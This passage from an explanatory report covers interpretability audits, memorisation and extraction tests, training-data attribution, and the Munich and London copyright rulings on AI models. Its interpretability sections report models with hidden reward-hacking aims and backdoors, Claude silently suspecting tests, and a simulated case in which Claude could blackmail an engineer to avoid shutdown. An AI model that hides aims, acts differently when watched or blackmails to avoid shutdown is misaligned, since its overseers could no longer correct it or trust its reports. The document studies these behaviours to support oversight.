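In earlier experiments, auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder only if its training data included the invented documents, so it may have helped mostly by letting them search for incriminating text. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with tools trained only on general text, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. With activation descriptions but no access to the model's training data, the auditor succeeded between 12 and 15 per cent of the time. Without the descriptions, it succeeded less than 3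 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

In a typical successful audit, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and read descriptions of the model's activations across the reply. Some descriptions labelled the behaviour as a known reward-model bias, and a few mentioned the Oxford study. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

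This is an improvement on a hard task, but at least 85 per cent of these audits still failed. The descriptions also varied by layer. Those from just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only the individual quirks. Someone auditing a new model wouldn't know in advance which layer to read. When auditors could search the early training data alone, they often found the Oxford documents almost at once, and the descriptions gave them no further advantage.

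Another test uses backdoors, which are behaviours that training has tied to a trigger. Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a model to write texts that strongly activate a given direction in another model. These texts revealed the hidden behaviour more often than did a search through existing documents for passages that activate the same direction.

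### Descriptions that are wrong

A fluent description can be false. For a line of verse about a carrot, an autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model pick out the claims in each description that could be checked against the text.

About 64 per cent of claims about the theme of a text were right, compared with 28 per cent of claims that named a particular person or thing and 24 per cent of claims about other specific details. Most false claims were still related to the subject. For example, the description for a passage about Korean historical records named a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention. A birthplace is a specific detail, so "Trieste" in a description of Velinga's activations would be the least reliable kind of claim.

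More training improved the reconstructions, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly level. Researchers working with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model began the training with deliberately false summaries. The resulting autoencoder explained 68 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 70 per cent for one trained normally, although only 0.7 per cent of its claims about the text were accurate. For the normal one, 7.6 per cent of claims were accurate, down from 21 per cent before reinforcement learning. Their model was small and their training data limited, and the descriptions for Opus 4.6 were much more accurate. Still, an accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, possibly because a few correct words about the last token provide most of the information the reconstruction requires.

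A verbaliser is itself a language model, so it can also describe a fact correctly by drawing on its own weights rather than the activation. Suppose the activation encodes only "Nora Velinga, cellist". The verbaliser could recognise the name, recall her birthplace, Trieste, from its own weights and include it in the description. Because the verbaliser began as a copy of the target model, this would still suggest that the target's weights held the birthplace, but it would not show that the target had retrieved it while answering. In the audit of the hidden aim, too, the verbaliser started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it already had some knowledge of the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a verbaliser could in principle infer things that an activation doesn't encode.

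Activation oracles have the additional problem that they can guess from the question. An oracle asked "Was she born in Trieste?" can produce a plausible yes without using the activation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question changed scores by up to 10 per cent either way. One oracle, asked about a reply about electronic locks, invented an explanation involving memorable brand names. An unprompted description has no question to guess from, so an unexpected word in it is better evidence.

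### Checking a description

The check that takes the least work is to see whether a claim recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Claims that did were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average, but the results for individual texts were too noisy to determine whether any one claim was true.

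A description is more convincing when a separate method confirms it. In one test, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a calculation tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before the tool replied. The researchers then used a separate method to trace how features influenced the output. They found that activity for "ends in 91" was already present when the model read the problem, and that it outweighed the activity for the tool's answer.

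An early version of the same model sometimes replied in Russian to prompts in English. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, as if the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

Researchers can also edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. The reconstructor turns the original and edited texts into activations, and the difference between them, Δ, gives a direction in which to push the model:

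Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

h′ = h + α |h| Δ / |Δ|

R is the reconstructor and α sets the strength of the push. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the descriptions already mentioned a rabbit. Replacing the rabbit in the descriptions with a mouse, and changing related words to match, changed the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house". The effect could partly reflect a general push towards the word "mouse".

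A second experiment rules that out. The prompt asked for an odd number, but a line of code in it showed a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common, although the edit didn't name any number. Small changes to the prompt also altered the model's choice, so the setting is fragile, but the result is good evidence that the description captured something the model was using.

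Anthropic reports that descriptions of Claude's internal states showed it suspecting a test in 16 per cent of runs that checked for destructive coding, although it never wrote this down. The figure was 26 per cent on a standard set of programming problems and under 1 per cent in ordinary conversations from users who had allowed Anthropic to train on them. Nobody can check directly what the model suspected, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that ought to affect it. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic tended to lower the measured suspicion, and pushing the activations towards or away from the idea of being tested moved it in the expected direction. These checks support comparisons between situations, but they don't establish that the percentages are exact.

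Feng's method generates texts that should activate a given direction, instead of describing the direction. The texts are easier to verify than a description because anyone can run them through the original model and measure whether they activate it. For directions taken from sparse autoencoder features, the texts succeeded for 89 per cent of features not used in training. But the auditor still has to work out what the texts have in common. If they all mentioned harbours, coffee houses and the bora wind, the direction might represent Trieste, or just windy ports.

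None of these checks helps when a description leaves out a fact. A description may omit Velinga's birthplace because the model has lost it, because the prompt didn't call for it, or because the verbaliser used its limited space for something else. Some information may also be hard to describe. For example, a model with a backdoor might be unable to describe the trigger even where a probe could detect it.

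### Use in monitoring

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that it is becoming more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly, because models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. He says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. His team at Anthropic has moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic has already used activation descriptions to examine Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release, but its researchers try to confirm the descriptions by independent methods before fully trusting them.

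Invented details are one reason for caution, and the computation required is another. An autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so describing the activation at every token becomes impractical once a transcript exceeds roughly 10,000 tokens. Auditors have to choose which tokens to examine, and they can miss even obvious things. In one simulated scenario, Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined the activations at 50 random tokens in each reply. Signs that Claude suspected a test appeared less often in those activations than open statements of that suspicion did in the replies.

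## Measuring memorised text and tracing facts to training documents

When a description of a model's activations mentions Trieste, the describing model may have invented it. A long passage of text is easier to test for, because a model is very unlikely to reproduce it word for word by accident. A model has memorised a training text when its weights encode the text strongly enough for the model to reproduce it. Researchers can't see this directly in the weights, so they look for extraction, in which the model outputs the text. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes extraction as an observable consequence of memorisation.

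### The probability of fifty tokens

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues began this line of research in 2021 by extracting training text from a language model, and in 2022 they used what is now the standard test. It gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from a training document and checks whether the model continues with exactly the other 50. With greedy decoding, the result is yes or no. But a model that samples its tokens can continue the same opening in many ways, so *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) measures how many attempts it would take to get the exact continuation. The probability of getting it on one attempt, P, is the product of the probabilities of its 50 tokens, as with the shorter answers "Trieste" and "Vienna" earlier.

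Researchers can calculate P, the probability of generating the passage in one attempt, without generating thousands of texts. They run the whole passage through the model once and multiply the probabilities it assigns to each next token in the passage. The chance of getting the passage at least once in n attempts is then 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ.

| Probability of each token | Probability of the passage | Attempts for even odds |
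|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 60% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5% | about 135 |
| 0.5 | 0.5⁵⁰ ≈ 1 in 10¹⁵ | about 800 trillion |

### Comparison with unseen text

A probability of 0.5 per cent is still strong evidence of memorisation, because a model that had never seen the passage would almost always give it a far lower one. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, using books published after the models' training had ended. In one novel, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, the most probable of about 62,000 passages had a probability of around 1 in 10 quadrillion. A probability of 0.5 per cent is trillions of times higher. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 per cent, which requires an average of about 87 per cent per token.

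Some text is so predictable that a model can complete it without having seen it word for word. Examples in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) include a run of December dates and the letters of the alphabet. Short passages are also easier to match by chance. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore compare training passages with similar unseen ones. They tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. When the model had to supply only 10 tokens, it matched 7.54 per cent of the training passages and an estimated 1.84 per cent of the unseen ones. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, and the one match among the supposedly unseen passages turned out not to be unseen.

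The same comparison can reveal when a prompt gives away the text. A chatbot can repeat the first line of a Harry Potter book if the prompt supplies it, but it can do the same with an unpublished sentence. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) argues that a milder version of this problem undermines *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 per cent of some books. That paper's prompts contained detailed summaries of the passages, and its measure counted matches as short as five words, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt. In 24 of its 243 results, the reported coverage was between 20 and 51 per cent, although no single attempt reproduced more than 20 consecutive words of the excerpt. Cooper, who also co-wrote the two studies above, accepts the paper's longest matches, which run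 to hundreds of words, as genuine extraction.

### How much of a book

The 2025 study covered 200 books and 14 open models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several of the models had trained on. The researchers started a new passage every 10 characters in each book and tested whether the 50 tokens after its opening could be extracted from the model. They calculated coverage, the share of the book's characters in at least one extractable passage.

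Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised, on average, about 0.6 per cent of random passages from Books3, but almost all of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The table compares the Harry Potter book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. It gives the percentage of each book that a model could reproduce, in pieces, at different minimum probabilities.

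| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9 | 75.4 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5 | 15.0 | 4.4 |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

All three models had trained on both books, so a book's presence in the training data is a poor guide to whether a model memorised it. A model can store too few bits per parameter to memorise most of its training text. Size doesn't fully explain the differences between the models. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49 per cent of *The Alchemist*, compared with about 6 per cent for Qwen 2.5 72B and 4 per cent for DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model. Models tended to memorise popular books most, perhaps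 because the internet contains many copies of their text.

These figures come from separate passages, each prompted with the book's own words. To see whether a model could produce a book without a new prompt for each passage, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue from its own output, supplying only the chapter headings. It generated nearly the whole of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, scoring 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

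Commercial chatbots are harder to test because users can't see the token probabilities and developers try to block copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four chatbots in August and September 2025. They counted only runs of at least 100 words that matched a book almost exactly and in the right order. By this measure, they recovered 95.8 per cent of the same Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. They also recovered almost all of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby* from Claude. For most combinations of book and model, they recovered 10 per cent or less, and they recovered nothing from a novel published after all four models' training cutoffs.

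The percentages are not a ranking of how much each model memorised, because the researchers used different settings for each one and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. Its 4 per cent still amounts to about 3,200 words.

### When a model does not reproduce a passage

GPT-4.1's refusal is only weak evidence that it had not memorised the later chapters. They might still have been in its weights, and the researchers found that starting from other points in a book could bring out different memorised text. Longer prompts can also bring out more. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when given openings of 50 tokens, and nearly 80 per cent when given openings of 800. An exact-match test can also miss a passage that the model reproduces with a few words changed. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained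 beam search* (2026) suggests that this affects small models more, because they tend to memorise passages less exactly.

A passage can leave a clear trace in a model's probabilities even if nobody could ever get the model to generate it. In a 2026 paper, Cooper and colleagues paired books from Llama 3.1's training data with later books by the same authors. They removed quotations from older works, such as lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in a recent Hunger Games novel. They then used the most probable passage left in the later book to set the threshold for memorisation in the earlier one. For Llama 3.1 70B, the threshold was between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the pair. Over 50 tokens, 10⁻²¹ is a modest average of about 38 per cent per token, which none of the remaining unseen passages exceeded.

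By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*. Yet only 12.3 per cent of the book consisted of passages that it would reproduce exactly within 100,000 attempts with 95 per cent certainty. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for the same certainty, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. The researchers can detect such passages only because they already have the text and can compute the probability the model assigns to it.

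The lower bar does not guarantee a particular rate of false alarms. In the Wikipedia test, the researchers can set that rate in advance because they have random samples of unseen text. Here they have only a single comparison book, and another book by the same author might contain a more predictable passage. The evidence is strongest for passages far above the bar. Even when the researchers raised the bar 100,000-fold, 55.6 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* still passed.

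### Wording and the fact it expresses

Memorising a sentence about Velinga is different from holding the fact it expresses. In a 50-token passage from a magazine profile, "Trieste" might be a single token. If the model gives it a probability of 0.95 and the other 49 tokens 0.5 each, the whole passage has a probability of about 2 in 10¹⁵. The model would fail the extraction test but still name the right city. The reverse also happens. Models could recite the invented biographies almost perfectly but could not answer questions about them.

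When Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1, the model had kept characters and events without reproducing the sentences. None of the text it generated counted as a match, but it described Ser Waymar facing the Others in the snow while Will looked on, as happens in the book's opening.

Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, studied the two kinds of memory together. They used GPT-4o to invent events, write about them in five styles, including news reports, blog posts and encyclopedia entries, and produce a structured fact sheet for each event. Then they trained Llama and Gemma models on either the documents or the fact sheets, mixed with ordinary web text, and tested them on multiple-choice questions. The models memorised the fact sheets very quickly, but training on them improved the models' answers less than training on the varied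 documents did.

This fits the earlier finding that varied wording helps a model connect facts to a name, but the experiment has two weaknesses. There were far fewer fact sheets than documents, so the models saw each sheet many more times, and repetition may have encouraged rote learning. Scores also rose, though slightly less, on questions about events that the researchers had left out of training, so some of the improvement must have come from learning what the invented material was generally like.

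Whether a model states a fact about someone can also depend on the name used in the question. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between memorising a fact about someone and being able to retrieve it through a particular name. If Velinga had also recorded under a stage name, a model might give her birthplace when asked about her by one name but not the other.

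### Which documents influence an answer

The most direct way to find out which documents led a model to answer "Trieste" would be to remove a document, retrain the model and see whether the answer changed. For a large model, this takes far too much compute to do for even a few documents. Influence functions instead use a single trained model to estimate the effect of removing a document.

They use gradients. A model's loss on a text is a penalty that grows as the model gives the text a lower probability. The gradient lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. Up to a scaling factor, the effect of adding a document d on the loss for an answer q is:

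change in loss on q ≈ −g(q) · H⁻¹ g(d)

Here g(q) and g(d) are the two gradients, and H⁻¹ corrects for the way the loss curves as the weights change. In a model with only two weights, the gradient for "Trieste" might be (2, 1) and the gradient for a concert review (3, 1). Without the correction, their dot product is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7, so training on the review lowers the loss on "Trieste" and thus makes it more likely. A recipe with the gradient (1, −2) gives 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0, so training on it has no effect on "Trieste".

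*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) describes a method, TrackStar, that made the calculation practical for an 8-billion-parameter model and its entire training set of 160 billion tokens, split into 365 million passages. TrackStar compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers, and the resulting index took up 87 terabytes. TrackStar also scales all the gradients to the same length. Without this step, long and irrelevant passages often ranked highest.

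For about 5,400 facts, the researchers compared TrackStar's ten highest-ranked passages with the top ten from BM25, an ordinary keyword search. They checked whether any of the passages stated the fact. Then they gave the model one extra training step on each passage and measured how much more probable the right answer became.

| Method | Facts with a passage that states them in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
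|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 percentage points |
| Keyword search | 84.5% | 0.83 percentage points |

Keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages affected the model more. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices raised the probability of the answer by 0.90 points, compared with 0.52 for sentences already known to state the fact. But the extra step came after training had finished, when the model may already have learned most of what it could from the plain statements, so this test could understate their original influence.

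Many influential passages supplied only part of an answer. For a question about where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a different man named Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model correctly answered Addis Ababa, but it may have guessed from the name. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam. Other passages made a particular answer more likely in general, and some seemed to be noise, such as a podcast listing for a question about Cadillac.

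Such results can help separate recall from guessing. If the most influential passages for "Trieste" are about other people called Velinga, the model may be guessing from her surname. The researchers saw something similar when they traced wrong answers. Only 7.1 per cent of the top passages supported the model's answer, often because that answer was also correct, as when the model called the comedian Ricky Gervais an actor. Many more passages matched only part of the question or the answer.

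As models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters and trained on more text, the passages that influenced them stated the fact more often. This suggests that larger models rely less on loose associations, but the largest model studied was small by current standards and answered only 32.4 per cent of the wider set of questions correctly.

Influence scores are also hard to interpret when many documents repeat a fact. If twenty pages state Velinga's birthplace, removing any one of them might change nothing, even though the model learned the answer from them together. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that such redundancy makes attribution less accurate, as do distracting documents. Different methods can also give different results about what influenced a model. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns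 that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim.

### Matching an answer to its training text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches training data for words that match a model's output instead of estimating influence. The tool works with the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training data. It sorts the data in advance so that it can search 4.6 trillion tokens and return results in about 4.5 seconds. For each reply, it highlights long or unusual phrases that also occur in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. For example, when a model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, users could open pages with the same words and judge how reliable those pages were.

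The researchers caution that a match doesn't show that the document caused or supports the answer. The search also misses sources that word the fact differently. If the model writes "Velinga was born in Trieste" and the only source calls her "a native of Trieste", there is no long phrase to match. A similar problem arises with computer code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables broke the code into short fragments that many documents shared, so the true source no longer ranked first for longer excerpts.

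Even a long match may not identify the source. When Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, they could extract a few passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, and were probably in the training data from other sources.

### Testing whether a document was in the training data

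Membership inference tests whether a model trained on a particular document, usually by checking whether the document's text is unusually predictable to the model. Extracting a long, distinctive passage from the model shows that the passage was in its training data, since a model can't memorise text it wasn't trained on. Weaker signals are much less reliable. A document may score highly because it is conventional or because the training data contained a near-copy, and a document the model did train on may score poorly because models don't memorise most of their training data.

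Even a correct test result is weak evidence of whether a model holds a fact. Suppose a test establishes that the training data included the only profile to mention Velinga's birthplace. The model may have learned nothing from the profile, or may have learned to continue its sentences without connecting her name to Trieste. If the profile was not in the training data, the model could still have learned the city from another document or inferred it from information about Italo Svevo.

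## When copyright and patent law treat a model as containing something

Copyright protects an author's expression, not the facts expressed. If a magazine publishes a profile of Nora Velinga, it can stop others from copying its sentences, but anyone may repeat that she was born in Trieste. A model that names Trieste but can't reproduce the profile holds the fact without holding a copy. To show that a model contains a work, a rightholder therefore needs evidence of memorised words, images or music, which a probe that detects facts would not provide.

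Only new inventions qualify for a patent, so an invention might not qualify if anyone could already have extracted it from a public model. But the leading cases on what a model contains are about copyright.

If a model's weights are a copy of a song, blocking the song in the model's replies doesn't remove the copy, and anyone who stores or distributes the weights may be copying the song too. Lemley and Cooper write that courts and litigants paid little attention to whether weights are copies until November 2025. Courts in London and Munich then ruled on the question within a week of each other and reached different results.

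### Song lyrics in ChatGPT

GEMA, the German society that licenses music for composers, lyricists and publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs, including Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". It argued that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics and reproduced large parts of them word for word in reply to simple requests. The court upheld most of GEMA's claims on 11 November 2025, according to *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

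The judges first had to decide whether the lyrics were in the models. PwC's *LG München* reports that they compared the originals with the outputs and ruled out a chance match because the lyrics were long and complex. Researchers infer memorisation from extraction in the same way, though they usually also measure how likely a chance match would be.

The judges then had to decide whether memorised lyrics legally count as a copy. EU law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part". German courts understand a reproduction as a physical fixation of a work that lets people perceive it, directly or with a device. Memorised lyrics meet both conditions, according to the headnotes of LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the official German text of the judgment. The court considered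 it irrelevant that the weights encode the lyrics only as probabilities.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, which lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The appeal was still open when Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* appeared in August 2026.

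### Photographs that nobody said were in the model

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. Both sides accepted that the training data included Getty's photographs. But Getty had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom, so it dropped its claim about the training during the proceedings. SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* explains that Getty also dropped its claim about the model's outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that produced them.

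That left a claim about importing the model. British law prohibits people from importing or dealing in an article that they know, or have reason to believe, is an "infringing copy" of a work. The term includes an imported article if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty argued as follows:

1. Training Stable Diffusion involved storing copies of Getty's photographs.
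2. If Stability had done this in the United Kingdom, making the weights would have infringed copyright.
3. The weights are therefore an infringing copy, whether or not they contain a photograph.

*Getty Images v Stability AI*, an account by another law firm, William Fry, points out that Getty did not claim that the model stored any of its works. Getty's argument depended on how Stability had made the model. Suppose someone abroad illegally photocopied a thousand cookbooks, worked out the average cooking time for each dish and brought only the list of times to Britain. By Getty's reasoning, the list might be an infringing copy of the cookbooks.

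Stability replied that an "article" has to be a physical object and that an infringing copy has to contain a copy. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the first argument but accepted the second, and she dismissed the claim on 4 November 2025. She wrote that the weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026).

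| | GEMA v OpenAI | Getty Images v Stability AI |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Lyrics of nine songs | Photographs |
| Legal question | Do the models contain a reproduction "in any form"? | Is the imported model an "infringing copy"? |
| Evidence about the weights | The models reproduced the lyrics in reply to simple prompts | Getty did not claim that the weights stored its photographs |
| Ruling | The memorised lyrics are copies | The model is not an infringing copy |
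| Appeal | Pending in August 2026 | Heard in the week of 9 November 2026 |

### Whether the rulings conflict

Lemley and Cooper describe the London court as finding the opposite of the Munich court. The results were opposite mostly because the evidence differed. The Munich judges had pages of lyrics that the models had reproduced. In London, the claimant did not dispute that the weights stored no photographs, so Smith did not need to decide what would follow if Stable Diffusion had memorised one.

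The wording of the two laws explains less. Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that copying under the British statute includes storing a work "in any medium by electronic means", which is about as broad as the European wording. A photographer who could get Stable Diffusion to reproduce a particular photograph might therefore still win in London.

The reasoning is harder to reconcile. If Smith meant that all model weights consist of learned patterns and so can never contain a copy, her view conflicts with that of the Munich court, which holds that sufficiently detailed patterns are a copy. But her remark seems to have been only about Getty's photographs, since no one in her court had argued that any model stores works. On that reading, the rulings are compatible.

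In December, Smith (2025) gave Getty permission to appeal in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*. She called the meaning of "infringing copy" for an AI model an important point that no court had considered. The Court of Appeal heard the case in the week of 9 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins, a model could be an infringing copy without containing any part of a work, and its legal status would depend on its history rather than its weights. If Getty loses, the status of a model that has memorised a work will probably remain open.

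### Melodies in a music generator

The Munich court extended its reasoning on 31 July 2026, in a case that GEMA brought against Suno, an American company whose model generates songs. Suno did not dispute that it had trained the model on millions of complete recordings from YouTube, including the six songs in the case. GEMA's staff and lawyers prompted the model with a song's original lyrics, its title and a style such as "Schlager" (German pop), and submitted outputs that resembled the original music.

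When a prompt contains a song's lyrics, the output can't show that the model has memorised them. But GEMA claimed only the music this time, and Munich Regional Court I (2026) explained that lyrics don't determine a melody. Although stressed syllables usually fall on stressed beats, the words leave the notes, rhythm, tempo and harmony open, so the same text could become a slow ballad or a fast dance song. The court reasoned that if the model produced the original melody, the melody must have come from the model.

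Suno objected that GEMA had provoked the matches with thousands of prompts. The court counted 3,779 prompts, of which only 338 concerned the six songs: 176 for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 for "Big in Japan" and between 4 and 14 for each of the others. It reasoned that repeating the same prompt doesn't steer a model, because the input, the weights and the resulting probabilities stay the same.

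That is correct, but repeated attempts make a chance match more likely, and GEMA said it had submitted the outputs that showed the infringement most clearly. If only one attempt in 176 produced a match, the success rate was about 0.6 per cent. That could still be strong evidence of memorisation, but GEMA's case would have been stronger with a comparison to songs outside Suno's training data, like the one Cooper and colleagues made with unseen books. The court ruled out chance because the songs were long and complex and the outputs matched them extensively, citing *The Files are in the Computer* (2025), by Cooper and James Grimmelmann. It also refused Suno's request for an expert report, partly because Suno had offered no plausible alternative explanation for the outputs.

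The court's definition of memorisation follows the distinction between information and expression. A model has memorised a work if its weights take over at least part of the work's content, but not if it has learned only patterns and correlations. The match need not be exact, since audio models discard fine detail during training. An analysis published by Conventus Law notes that this relaxes the standard in the OpenAI ruling, which described the lyrics as taken over "completely".

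Suno also argued that its model was too small to hold even 1 per cent of its training data. The court considered this irrelevant because GEMA had claimed only that the model contained six songs. The research on books supports the court, since it shows that a model can memorise almost all of a few books and very little of the rest.

Suno also argued that a copy needs a stable, identifiable place in storage, whereas a model only makes certain outputs more probable. The judges compared the model to a progressively stored JPEG, whose information is scattered through the file, and to an MP3, which counts as a copy even though it discards part of the sound. These comparisons answer the objections that the song has no single location and that some detail is missing. They are weaker against the argument about probability, because a music player gets the same song from an MP3 every time, while Suno's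 model might need many attempts. The court replied that the weights themselves don't change, and that the law doesn't require a copy to be repeatable.

### Information that developers may take

Suno also relied on the EU exception for text and data mining, which allows people to copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them, unless the rightholder has opted out. The Munich court accepted that the exception can cover AI training. Analysis extracts information, including the statistical patterns a model learns, and copyright doesn't protect information as such. But the court held that the exception doesn't cover copies that remain in the weights, because they play no part in any further analysis. A developer may therefore use the exception to learn from a song how disco music usually sounds, but not to keep a copy of the song in the model.

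According to Conventus Law, the judges added that if current technology can't prevent memorisation, the exception doesn't cover training on protected works at all. This could affect nearly every developer. In another case, a judge at the EU's Court of Justice asked Google about the risk of memorisation, and its lawyer acknowledged that statistical systems can't completely rule it out, Hong reported for Courthouse News. But the Munich court had a narrower reason to rule against Suno, which had bypassed YouTube's download protection and so didn't have lawful access to the recordings. The judgment was open to appeal, and a higher court could reject the statement about memorisation without changing the result.

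### Objections to the Munich rulings

Wyczik (2025), in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, criticises the OpenAI ruling for treating statistical relationships as copies. One of his arguments relies on the estimate by Morris and colleagues that models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. For a model with a billion parameters, that is about 450 megabytes, far less than the training data. Wyczik infers that models can't store entire works word for word.

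The estimate limits how much a model can memorise in total, but any particular song or book may still be in the weights. A novel of 80,000 words takes up about half a megabyte as plain text, so 450 megabytes would have room for roughly 900 such novels.

Wyczik's criticism of the evidence is stronger. The court seems to have relied on some very short fragments, such as a chorus of 25 words, or about 33 tokens, while researchers usually require 50 tokens. Wyczik wants courts to consider whether the extraction can be repeated, whether it works for long passages and how much probability the model assigns to the text. Courts could ask for these tests, which already exist, but the results might not have helped OpenAI. A chatbot that outputs 25 words of a particular chorus from little more than the song's title, without the opening text that extraction tests supply, is unlikely to have produced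 them by chance.

Wyczik proposes that the law should recognize a copy only when people can perceive the work through normal use of the medium. The Munich court rejected such a limit in the Suno case, holding that a copy can exist even if perceiving it takes special knowledge, such as full access to the model's parameters. Wyczik's rule would keep the definition of a copy from covering anything an expert could reconstruct with enough effort. It probably would not have helped OpenAI, because asking a chatbot for the words of a song is a normal way to use it. It might have helped Suno more, at least on the song that took 176 prompts.

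Wyczik also argues that the law should excuse accidental memorisation. An EU exception allows the incidental inclusion of a work "in other material". The Munich court held that the other material must itself be a work, which a model is not, but Wyczik points out that the directive does not say so. IPKat, the blog that published his post, later noted an EU court adviser's remark that incidental copies are still copies, and suggested that it might be relevant to memorisation. That remark is compatible with Wyczik's argument, because a developer needs an exception only if there is a copy. He could accept that the lyrics in GPT-4 are copies and still argue that OpenAI may keep them.

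### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

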